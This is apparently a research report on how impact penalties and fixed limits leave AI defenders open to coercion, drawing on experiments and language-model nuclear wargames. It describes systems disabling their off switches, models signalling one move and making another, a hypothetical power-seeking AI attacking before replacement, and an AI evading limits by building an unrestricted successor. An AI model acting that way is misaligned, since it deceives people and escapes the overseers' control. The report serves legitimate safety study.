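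Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because a system could gain ability by avoiding being switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues found some support for this. When they compared the world with one in which the system had never acted, systems penalised only for losses disabled the off switch, while those penalised for all changes left it alone.

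All these methods need a weight on impact. The system does nothing if the weight is too high, and the penalty doesn't protect anyone if it is too low. Designers could start high and reduce the weight until the system does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a small reduction might take it straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people might not notice when the system had left the safe range, because it could foresee long-term effects that they could not.

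A newer method, used in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts the weight while the system runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits a system that makes many small mistakes. It is less useful against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, because a single disaster barely changes a long-run rate.

### Choosing a baseline

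The baseline determines which harms the system treats as its own. Researchers have considered three main baselines, and each would affect the AI defender of an electricity network differently.

| Baseline | The present is compared with | Main problem | Effect on a grid defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the system began | The system may block other people's legitimate changes | It treats an attacker's damage as a loss to prevent |
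| Inaction | The world if the system had never acted | The system may undo its own good work | It may have a reason to reverse a successful rescue |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the system does nothing at this step | Harm that would follow from doing nothing goes uncounted | It can let an attack proceed without penalty |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with measuring impact against the starting state by simulating a robot in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot takes it off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, solves this because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

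But the inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own work. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a continuing impact. The robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A grid defender with the same objective might expel an intruder and then let it back in.

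Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The system is penalised for the rescue once and has no reason to undo it. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, this stepwise baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility.

These results favour the stepwise baseline for preventing accidents, but a defender also has to deal with people who intend harm. The change that stops the robot from taking a customer's lunch also removes its incentive to stop an intruder from blacking out a town. The baseline treats the customer's meal and the blackout alike, because other people would cause both if the system did nothing.

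Krakovna and colleagues recognise a related weakness. If a system is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. The system could therefore spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say one is hard to define for every task. In a conflict, an attacker can influence what happens by default.

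### How a threat exploits the penalty

The following example is derived from the definitions above, not from an experiment. The simulations in the two papers included conveyor belts and pedestrians, but no agents that made threats.

Suppose that isolating the intruder's machines is worth 5 to the defending system and has an impact of 1. With a weight of 1 on impact, acting scores 4 and doing nothing scores 0, so the system acts. The intruder now vows to cause a blackout with an impact of 20 if the system acts. If the system believes the vow with probability p, acting scores

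5 − 1 − 20p = 4 − 20p.

This is below 0 whenever p is above 20 percent. If the system thinks the intruder is more likely than that to carry out the threat, doing nothing is the better choice, and the intruder keeps the machines.

An intruder whose threat is less believable can make up for this by threatening something worse. If the threatened impact is H, the system gives in when p, the probability it assigns to the intruder carrying out the threat, is above 4/H, so a larger H lowers the probability needed.

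| Impact of the threatened harm | Belief needed to stop the system |
|---|---|
| 5 | 80% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

Armstrong and Levinstein's objective is especially exposed to this, because it caps the value of the task but not the penalty. Relative reachability, by contrast, never exceeds 1, so a penalty based on it cannot exceed its weight. With a weight of 20, for example, an attacker could threaten the system with a penalty of at most 20. The attacker could not make up for a barely believable threat by exaggerating it, although a believable threat would still work.

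Reducing the weight on impact makes the system harder to coerce but also more dangerous. With a weight of 0.2, even a blackout that was certain to happen would subtract only 4 from its score. Acting would score 5 − 0.2 − 4 = 0.8, so the system would ignore the threat. But the same system would black out the city itself to complete any other task worth 5. The penalty applies equally to harm the system does and harm an attacker does in response, so designers cannot lower the weight on one without lowering it on the other.

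Now suppose that doing nothing is also harmful, because the intruder will use the seized machines to cut off a neighbouring town. Cutting off the town has an expected impact of 6, and isolating the machines would prevent it. The next table compares three penalties. The first two count only losses, so saving the town does not offset a blackout in the city.

| What the penalty counts | Score for acting | Score for doing nothing | The system acts if p is below |
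|---|---|---|---|
| Losses compared with the starting state | 4 − 20p | −6 | 50% |
| Losses compared with doing nothing | 4 − 20p | 0 | 20% |
| All changes compared with doing nothing | −2 − 20p | 0 | It never acts |

The town's blackout counts against the system only in the first row. In the third row, the system would not act even if nobody had threatened it, because saving the town is a large change. This is a simplification, since attainable utility measures what the system could do afterwards, not harm to towns. But Armstrong and Levinstein accept a similar result, in which a single low-impact AI would refuse to help aim a laser that could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

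"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes using two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each calculates one of the laser's two coordinates, assuming the other AI is switched off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and its own impact to be low, but together they hit the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can move around and discover that both are active. People must also decide in advance which large impact they want, which is easier for an asteroid than for an intruder who changes plans in response to the defence.

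Designers could also add the town's safety to the system's task, so that the system would score worse if it did nothing. They would then have to list everything else that an attacker might harm, which the impact penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

The usual remedy for delayed harm makes threats more effective. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase does not break until later, so a comparison made immediately afterwards misses the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare an imagined future in which the system takes the action and then does nothing more with one in which it does nothing from the start. If the system can predict the intruder's reaction, the retaliatory blackout appears only in the future where it acts, so the blackout counts as an effect of its action.

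That method probably also overstates the threat, because in the imagined future the system does nothing while the intruder retaliates. If the system could reduce the damage from 20 to 5 by continuing to defend the network, it should act unless p is above 80 percent. Because the method leaves out this later defence, the system gives in once p is above 20 percent.

Without the remedy, a system could ignore real dangers. Turner and colleagues describe a system that can disable its off switch shortly before shutdown. An immediate comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actually being shut down gives 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. Their experiments used a γ of 0.996, which makes the second penalty 250, and the version that did not look ahead disabled the off switch.

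### Rules that forbid kinds of action

A designer can instead forbid particular actions, such as cutting power to a city. A system that is allowed to isolate machines can still do so when the intruder threatens a blackout, because the intruder would be the one to cut the power. The decision doesn't depend on the probability p, so the intruder gains nothing by making the threat.

This firmness does harm when the threat is real. The system will isolate the machines even if it is certain that the city will lose power, and even if the city matters far more than the machines. The escalation game had the same trade-off, where a defender that could not concede deterred some attackers and suffered the full attack from others.

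The rule is less clear when the intruder has rigged the machines so that disconnecting one causes the blackout, as in the hostage example. If setting off the blackout counts as cutting the power, the intruder can block any response. If it does not, the system may set off disasters it could easily foresee.

A rule that ignores everything other people do in response would also be unsafe, because the system could cause harm through others. Naiff and Goel describe a finding by Armstrong that a system can evade some limits on its power by creating a second system that does not have them. It might instead persuade a person to do what it is not allowed to do. Designers therefore have a reason to count other people's reactions, even though doing so lets an attacker coerce the system by threatening a bad one.

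To make the system disregard only threats, a designer would have to distinguish them from legitimate warnings. The system should listen if an engineer warns that disconnecting a machine will cut off a hospital. An intruder may give the same warning, and it may be true because the intruder made the hospital depend on that machine.

Chatbots already have restrictions on the kinds of output they produce. Naiff and Goel give the example of ChatGPT, which its developer trained with human ratings to decline certain conversations. They treat a refusal as equivalent to doing nothing, and note that people found many ways around the restrictions. Declining is usually a safe default for a chatbot, but a grid defender that declines to act may let an attacker take over the network.

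### What a majority can and cannot copy

The cases so far involve one system and one attacker. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers a world in which people with cautious AI systems control most resources and a few dangerous systems control the rest. He asks whether caution would make those people lose their influence.

Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1 percent. If people divide into 99 equal groups, and each can use any strategy the AI uses, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so together they would keep about 99 percent. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the premise strategy-stealing. It holds if, for every way the AI could gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources could gain about as much. Making money, for example, is easy to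 copy because the profits can go into anyone's account.

He lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may not be able to build AI systems that share their goals at all. Several others resemble the predicament of a low-impact defender:

- **Human fragility.** An AI that does not need living people can threaten them with an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems they depend on. People cannot make the same threat in return. The asymmetry may also favour people, because machines depend on complex infrastructure.
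- **Persuasion.** If a system does whatever a particular person wants, an attacker can manipulate the person instead of defeating the system.
- **Bargaining.** Agents with 1 percent of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. The other 99 percent cannot copy this strategy.
- **Recklessness.** An agent that does not care whether the world survives can use profitable but dangerous methods that others avoid.
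- **Scruples.** An agent with no preferences about how it acquires resources may overtake those that refuse to use certain means.

The bargaining case is an extreme form of the hostage problem. If the majority concedes, its share falls from 99 to 50 percent. If it refuses and the threat is real with probability t, its expected share is 99(1 − t) percent. Assuming it values its share in proportion to its size, it should refuse if t is below about 49.5 percent. A majority that never accepts more than a 1 percent risk of destruction would concede even when t is just above 1 percent, giving up 49 percentage points to avoid an expected loss of about 1.

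Carrying out the threat would destroy the minority's own 1 percent, so the threat is credible only if the minority has bound itself to act or does not value what it has. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is. He worries less about recklessness, because he thinks it is much easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident.

He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. His list gives reason to doubt that it is close enough in a conflict. Acquiring money and computing power is easy to copy, but a threat works precisely when the target is unwilling to make the same one. A commitment to low impact guarantees that there are threats the defender is unwilling to make.

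In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai raises the related objection that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also act on their mistakes. It will therefore do worse than one that pursues their real interests with full skill, especially when hostile systems can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replies that users can give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep them in control of it. This answers part of the objection, since a system with broad instructions does not need to ask about every decision, but an obedient system will still keep to a bad limit if a user sets one.

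### Whether conflict rewards systems without limits

Some writers argue that competition between AI systems will favour those without limits. A 2024 essay, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, applies this argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to produce actions people rate highly. The essay predicts that AI will make conflict cheaper and open it to small groups such as scammers and gangs. It argues that opponents will exploit any fixed habit, so winning will require choosing a goal and using whatever means achieve it. According to the essay, such a system would be disastrous because nobody has written down a goal that would be safe to pursue without limit.

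The essay also argues that human ratings would be useless in such a fight. People would respond too slowly, and they could not judge actions meant to confuse an enemy. The first systems to fight might also belong to people who had not trained them responsibly.

A commenter on the essay objects that the world is already full of conflict between parties that are far from single-minded, and that if one side tries to dominate by any means, the others can unite against it. The commenter also suggests that AI may help large defenders more than small attackers by making complicated systems easier to understand.

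The objection is persuasive against the claim that conflict must turn every participant into an unlimited maximiser, since India defeated Pakistan's incursion at Kargil while keeping to a strict limit. But the point about speed does not depend on that claim. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network test, the best model took a median of 15.4 hours. An attack of that length would leave people time to approve a major response, though not every small step, and faster attacks would leave them less time.

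Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic about defence. Artificial general intelligences (AGIs) are systems with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs might fail to protect people from dangerous ones, because attacking may be easier than defending and people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act. Byrnes also argues that better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society would probably not be enough.

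The remaining options Byrnes considers are extreme. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or build a vast defence system after a first catastrophe. They could also rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning people could not readily correct them or switch them off. He thinks responsible people would be reluctant to use AGIs so aggressively, and that mistakes in carrying out these measures could be disastrous.

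If attacking is much easier than defending, a low-impact commitment hinders a defender, who has to disable attackers before they strike. Otherwise, most of the defender's work is repairs, backups and removing intruders, which the commitment allows. The balance between attack and defense may also vary with the kind of attack. For example, the damage from an engineered plague would be much harder to repair than a compromised network.

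### Drastic measures against a rogue AI

Even a defender with no limit on how much impact its actions have may lack a drastic response that works. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures that the United States might take quickly and on its own against an AI that has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and threatens a catastrophe.

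The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, where they would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The explosions could also cripple the power grids that people need, and they would look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear states.

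Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would be hard to achieve. One method is to target the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of the addresses would keep many services working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key cables might disrupt most traffic but would not stop all of it.

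An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet. The third measure is to release specialised programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt down its copies. Vermeer considers this better targeted but speculative, and warns that people might lose control of these programs too.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that planning and prevention matter more. A defender therefore loses little by ruling out drastic measures against this kind of opponent. The stronger side in such a contest can do enormous damage without hitting its target.

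The same reasoning applies less well to the electricity company. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and thinks they would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets. A regional shutdown is a local measure against a known intruder, and in the original example it would work. The company's limit therefore rules out an effective response, whereas a promise never to set off nuclear explosions over data centres would not.

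### Who else can stop the attacker

Christiano points out at the end of his post that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying its methods. For instance, it can arrest a blackmailer without blackmailing anyone. But the majority has to agree to act, and it has to act before the minority acquires the means to destroy everything. After that, any attempt to stop the minority may set off the disaster.

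Early attackers may be weak enough to stop. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the first AI systems to seek power against human wishes may be only as strong as humanity, or weaker. Such a system might attack anyway because it expects its developer to replace it within months. If it places no value on a future in which it no longer exists, even a 2 percent chance of success is better than waiting. A threat of punishment would hardly deter it, since it expects to lose everything anyway. People would have to rely on denial, which means making the attack fail, and a low-impact system can help with that.

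People can also keep the power to escalate even if their AI systems lack it. Suppose the electricity company's rule applied only to its AI, and the engineers could still order a regional shutdown. An intruder could no longer be sure that the company would stop at isolating machines. As in the escalation game, that doubt may be enough to deter the intruder, regardless of whether a machine or a person would order the shutdown.

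*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise that rehearsed a decision of this kind. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. Leaving the largest decisions to people gives an attacker a reason to deceive or manipulate them.

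Removing the AI's limit would bring back the danger the limit was meant to prevent. Suppose an AI defender handles 10,000 alarms a year, only one of which justifies a regional shutdown, and it wrongly orders a shutdown for one in every thousand of the others. It would black out the region by mistake about ten times a year. Even with a hundredth of that error rate, it would do so about once every ten years.

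## Language models in simulated crises

The tests of impact penalties described above involved no threats. Experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come closer to this report's subject because two models can threaten and attack each other over many turns. In the most detailed of these experiments, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models fought simulated nuclear crises. Payne gave none of them a limit, but one model often behaved as though it had one.

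Earlier experiments mostly tested whether models escalate at all. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five models they studied escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. He objects that such studies were usually too short or too simple to show how a side acquires a reputation and how its opponent uses it.

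### Payne's tournament

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met in six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the models led two fictional countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

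Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. Afterwards, each could compare the other's recent signals with its actions, and major deceptions stayed in its memory for longer.

Payne replaced the 44 rungs of Kahn's ladder with 30 options. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these options, but each had a hidden value that determined the score.

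| Options | Value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Eight concessions | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, a small pullback |
| Return to the start line | 0 | All forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| Eleven non-nuclear steps | 3 to 100 | Formal protests, sanctions, a full-scale assault (80) |
| Nuclear threats and first use | 125 to 450 | Moving tactical weapons forward (175), a strike on a military target (450) |
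| Nuclear campaign | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes (725), a threat to destroy cities (850) |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

Territory shifted each turn towards the side that took the higher action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory would win.

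### How opponents read GPT-5.2's restraint

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

| GPT-5.2's record | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Average action | 78 | 200 |
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

The model was only relatively restrained. Its average action of 78 is close to a full-scale conventional assault, which would break any low-impact rule. But without a deadline, it rarely went beyond nuclear threats, even while it was losing and, according to Payne, held 57 percent of the two sides' combined nuclear power.

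GPT-5.2 never announced a limit and often suggested that it had none. It made 241 conditional threats during the tournament, while Claude made 34, but GPT-5.2 repeatedly failed to carry its threats out. In one game it promised "appropriate measures" if its opponent used nuclear weapons. Claude made a tactical nuclear strike that same turn, while GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude had already concluded in another game that GPT-5.2's repeated retreats undermined its threats.

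*Shall we play a game?* (2026), a shorter account by Payne, describes opponents "safely escalating beyond where it would follow". This resembles Schelling's erosion, in which an attacker discovers a limit by testing it. A defender may therefore reveal a secret limit through its behaviour, and may reveal it faster by making threats it does not carry out.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, which earned it a reputation for reliability. But at the middle levels, 70 percent of the time, it went further than it had signalled. Claude won all six of its no-deadline games against other models.

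In games with a deadline, the same reading of GPT-5.2 was disastrous for its opponents. In one game, Claude led by almost 4 points with one turn left after the current one. It thought GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat showed weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In another game, GPT-5.2 had often signalled stronger action than it took, and on turn 18 it threatened a nuclear attack but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini predicted another conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes.

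Gemini and Claude treated GPT-5.2's restraint in the current game as evidence of a lasting limit. Over the whole tournament, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, far above the 19 percent chance of disaster that deterred the attacker in the worked example. An opponent with access to GPT-5.2's full record would have had good reason to be careful.

This helps a defender with a real limit only if attackers cannot tell it apart from a defender that is merely being patient. A defender with a real limit could not have won the deadline games the way GPT-5.2 did, by using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

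Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may have taught it to avoid aggressive answers, but he cannot prove this without access to OpenAI's training data. The restraint was not absolute. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons on the last turn of one game, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It still never chose the highest option, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets.

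For a designer, a system whose caution gives way when it believes time is running out is worse than one with a limit that an attacker can exploit. An attacker may take advantage of the system's caution for most of a crisis, then provoke a drastic response with a false deadline, which is easy to invent.

### Escalation without concessions

Payne's results do not show that escalating makes an opponent give in. He counted 268 actions at or above the nuclear level, including threats, after which the opponent had another turn. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of them. They de-escalated even less often after actual nuclear strikes, 18 percent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent (4 of 28) by another. After conditional threats, they de-escalated 27 percent of the time, about as often as after nuclear actions in general.

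No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return to the start line, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. Models de-escalated by fighting less fiercely, without giving the other side what it wanted.

The escalation game gives the attacker an advantage over a defender that is willing to concede. GPT-5.2 refused to concede but still lost, because the scoring rule gave territory to whichever side took the stronger action. In the worked example's terms, escalation had a high chance of success (q) whatever the defender did next. An intruder who blacks out a city is in a weaker position, because the blackout does not stop the engineers from isolating the seized machines.

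The models may also have made no concessions because of their instructions. In one scenario, Payne told them that backing down would cause allies to defect. In another, he told the model playing a declining power that retreat would bring challenges around the world. Human leaders hear such arguments too, but they also hear from people who would rather give up some territory than risk a nuclear war.

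### How much the rules explain

Under Payne's scoring rule, a side that consistently escalates less than its opponent steadily loses territory, so the tournament results don't show whether restraint would lose under other rules. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained while it was losing, and other models identified and exploited this restraint.

A second rule rewarded the first use of nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities had a nominal value of 850, but it counted as only 350 until either side had carried out a nuclear strike. This incentive may help explain why at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

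The country with the nuclear advantage started with only 39 percent of the two sides' combined conventional power. A model that led this country and held back its nuclear weapons gave up its main strength and fought where it was weaker. India, by contrast, had the stronger army at Kargil and could win within its limit. Payne also made the country with the nuclear advantage the aggressor in every game. When GPT-5.2 led that country, its instructions were to press for gains rather than protect something it already held.

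The number of games is also small, but luck is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.2 losing all four of its games without a deadline. If its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, this would have happened about 3 percent of the time. Easier opponents in the deadline games don't fully explain the difference either, since GPT-5.2 lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with a deadline.

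But the games with deadlines also had different stories. According to the instructions in one deadline scenario, survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent struck. In another, all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A model might use nuclear weapons in these games because of the instructions rather than the time limit. Payne mentions early rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back even in the first of these scenarios when nobody enforced the deadline, which suggests that the time limit mattered. However, he does not include those rounds in his list of games without a deadline.

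Accidents also affected the results. Once a model took an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make a model look more aggressive, and that Payne counted their effects as the model's behaviour. Accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the tournament's three strategic nuclear wars, although GPT-5.2 had chosen lower options in both.

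These two accidents ended games that GPT-5.2 won against Gemini. It might have won them anyway, since its choices were already extreme. If it had lost both, it would have won 4 of 8 games with a deadline, compared with 0 of 4 without one. The probability of a contrast that large arising by chance is about 14 percent, up from 3 percent for the actual record.

Restraint was a disadvantage against an opponent that exploited it, but two restrained sides avoided a war. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the territorial balance had barely changed after 40 turns. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

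Claude also had a limit. It never went beyond threatening to destroy cities, yet it won 8 of its 12 games against other models. Its limit was so high that opponents rarely went past it. GPT-5.2 lost its games without a deadline because its opponents were willing to escalate further than it was, not simply because it had a limit.

### Restraint in a simpler game

An earlier experiment tested a similar kind of restraint in a game without nuclear weapons or national leaders. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

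Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase, replacing copies of those that scored badly. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each began with two copies among 24 players.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | OpenAI model cooperates | Gemini cooperates | OpenAI copies at the end | Gemini copies at the end |
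|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% | 0 | 16 |

The OpenAI model was the more cooperative of the two, but it still did well when matches were long. In those with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, it usually retaliated when an opponent exploited it, cooperating in the next round only 15.5 percent of the time.

When matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, they lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, so a player that defected first usually escaped punishment. Gemini defected almost every time, and the OpenAI model disappeared by the third phase. Their final scores were similar, at 2.207 and 2.171 points per move. But the selection rule squared each strategy's score relative to the average and removed weak strategies when the population grew too large, so a small disadvantage could lead to extinction.

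Limited responses therefore protected a cooperative player when its opponent expected to meet it again. They do little to deter an attacker that needs to succeed only once, like most players in the short matches. A final tournament with three language models also suggests that a forgiving player can survive. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation 62.6 percent of the time after an opponent exploited it, more often than the OpenAI model, and it ended with more copies.

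However, the prisoner's dilemma leaves out the central problem for a low-impact defender, which is that an opponent can escalate to a level the defender has ruled out. Neither player can do this in the prisoner's dilemma, because the worst move is defection and both players can make it.

### When models do not exploit an advantage

A stronger side does not always use its advantage. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which language models led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They tried three versions:

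- **No set goals.** The models chose their own aims. They demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war.
- **An advantage for Red.** Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations.
- **A goal for Red.** League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

Red attacked when it was given a reason to want the territory, but giving it better weapons did not make it attack. This fits the escalation game, in which a defender's low limit creates an opportunity, but an attacker makes a demand only if it prefers the prize to the status quo.

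League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in a second way, because the models could describe any move instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered, and they propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

When moves are open-ended, someone has to decide what each one achieves. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that when a language model makes those decisions, its rulings can themselves cause escalation. Payne's fixed scoring avoids this problem but has a built-in reward for aggression.

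*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes another example of an unused advantage. In its simple game between the United States and Denmark over Greenland, game theory predicts that the United States will apply pressure and Denmark will accept. When language models played the game in English without any prompt encouraging coercion, they cooperated 87 percent of the time. A model's training may therefore make it a less aggressive attacker than game theory predicts, but that does little to protect a defender against a person or a system with other aims.

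Training could also push models the other way. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that models learn about nuclear crises from texts full of threats and resolve, with much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also tend to publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

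That objection is weaker when the question is how AI attackers and defenders would behave. Even then, the results may not apply to the models OpenAI has released since, including GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the simulated company network. Those models may be more or less willing to exploit a cautious opponent.

### Testing a fixed limit

GPT-5.2 was free to abandon its restraint, and its opponents had to guess whether it would. A low-impact commitment binds the defender, and its opponents know about it. To test such a commitment directly, researchers could forbid one side to escalate above a certain level and tell its opponent about the rule in half of the games. They would need to use the same scenarios with and without deadlines, and to let the restrained side keep some territory by defending it well. Comparing games in which the opponent did and did not know the rule would show how much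 harm publishing the limit does.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of a particular language can make a model more restrained. An answer could help designers build a cautious defender, but it would not show whether an attacker would exploit that caution.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published in December with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares how leading models answer questions about nuclear policy. The answers could show which models favour restraint. Payne's games give reason to test the same models again under a deadline and against an opponent that has had time to learn how they usually respond.

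## What a defender can do without raising its limit

A defender can keep its limit and still change what an attacker expects to gain by escalating. The worked example of the escalation game can be used to compare the options. In it, an escalated attack wins a prize worth 10 with probability q, does 8 worth of harm to the defender, and subtracts 4 from the attacker's payoff. A conflict in kind subtracts 1 from the attacker's payoff.

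| Remedy | What it changes | How much is enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The chance that escalation succeeds | q below 0.3 |
| Resilience | The harm an escalated attack does | Harm below 6.5 if q is 0.35, but no reduction is enough if q is above 0.4 |
| Many small responses | What the attacker gains by escalating | A reduction of more than 7 if q is 1 |
| Divided authority, or doubt about the limit | The attacker's belief that a drastic response may follow | About 19 percent if q is 1 |
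| Refusing concessions | The attacker's hope of winning without a fight | A firm refusal, but only if q is below 0.4 |

### Denial and resilience

Denial, which Glenn Snyder distinguished from punishment in 1961, makes an attack less likely to succeed. For example, the electricity company could lower q by requiring two people to approve any command that cuts power to the city, so that an intruder with one stolen account could not cause a blackout. Keeping manual switches that no software can override would also lower q.

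Resilience reduces the harm from attacks that succeed. At q = 0.35, a defender's chance of keeping the prize by resisting an escalated attack is worth 6.5, so it should resist only if the expected harm is less than that. It should concede if the harm is 8, but resist if backup generators and faster repairs cut the harm to 6. The attacker would then lose 0.5 on average by escalating, so it has no reason to start. Above q = 0.4, however, the attacker profits from escalating even if the defender resists, and resilience may only lead the defender to fight instead of conceding.

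Threats to infrastructure are more favourable to the defender, because a blackout succeeds only if the company gives in. If the city can manage without power for a day, the company is under less pressure to give in, so resilience lowers both q and the harm.

Resilience can also widen what the limit allows, if the limit is measured by harm. If every hospital and water pump in the region had its own power supply, a one-hour regional shutdown would do little damage, so a company with such a limit could order one. Resilience would not add options for a company whose rule simply forbids cutting power to a city. Similarly, moving likely hostages out of reach both weakens the attacker's threat and lets the defender use more of its permitted responses.

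Dispersal works only if the parts fail separately. Suppose the company splits control of the city among ten networks, and an intruder has a 50 percent chance of breaking into each. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of controlling the whole city is about 0.1 percent. If all ten run the same software, one flaw may open them all, leaving the chance at 50 percent.

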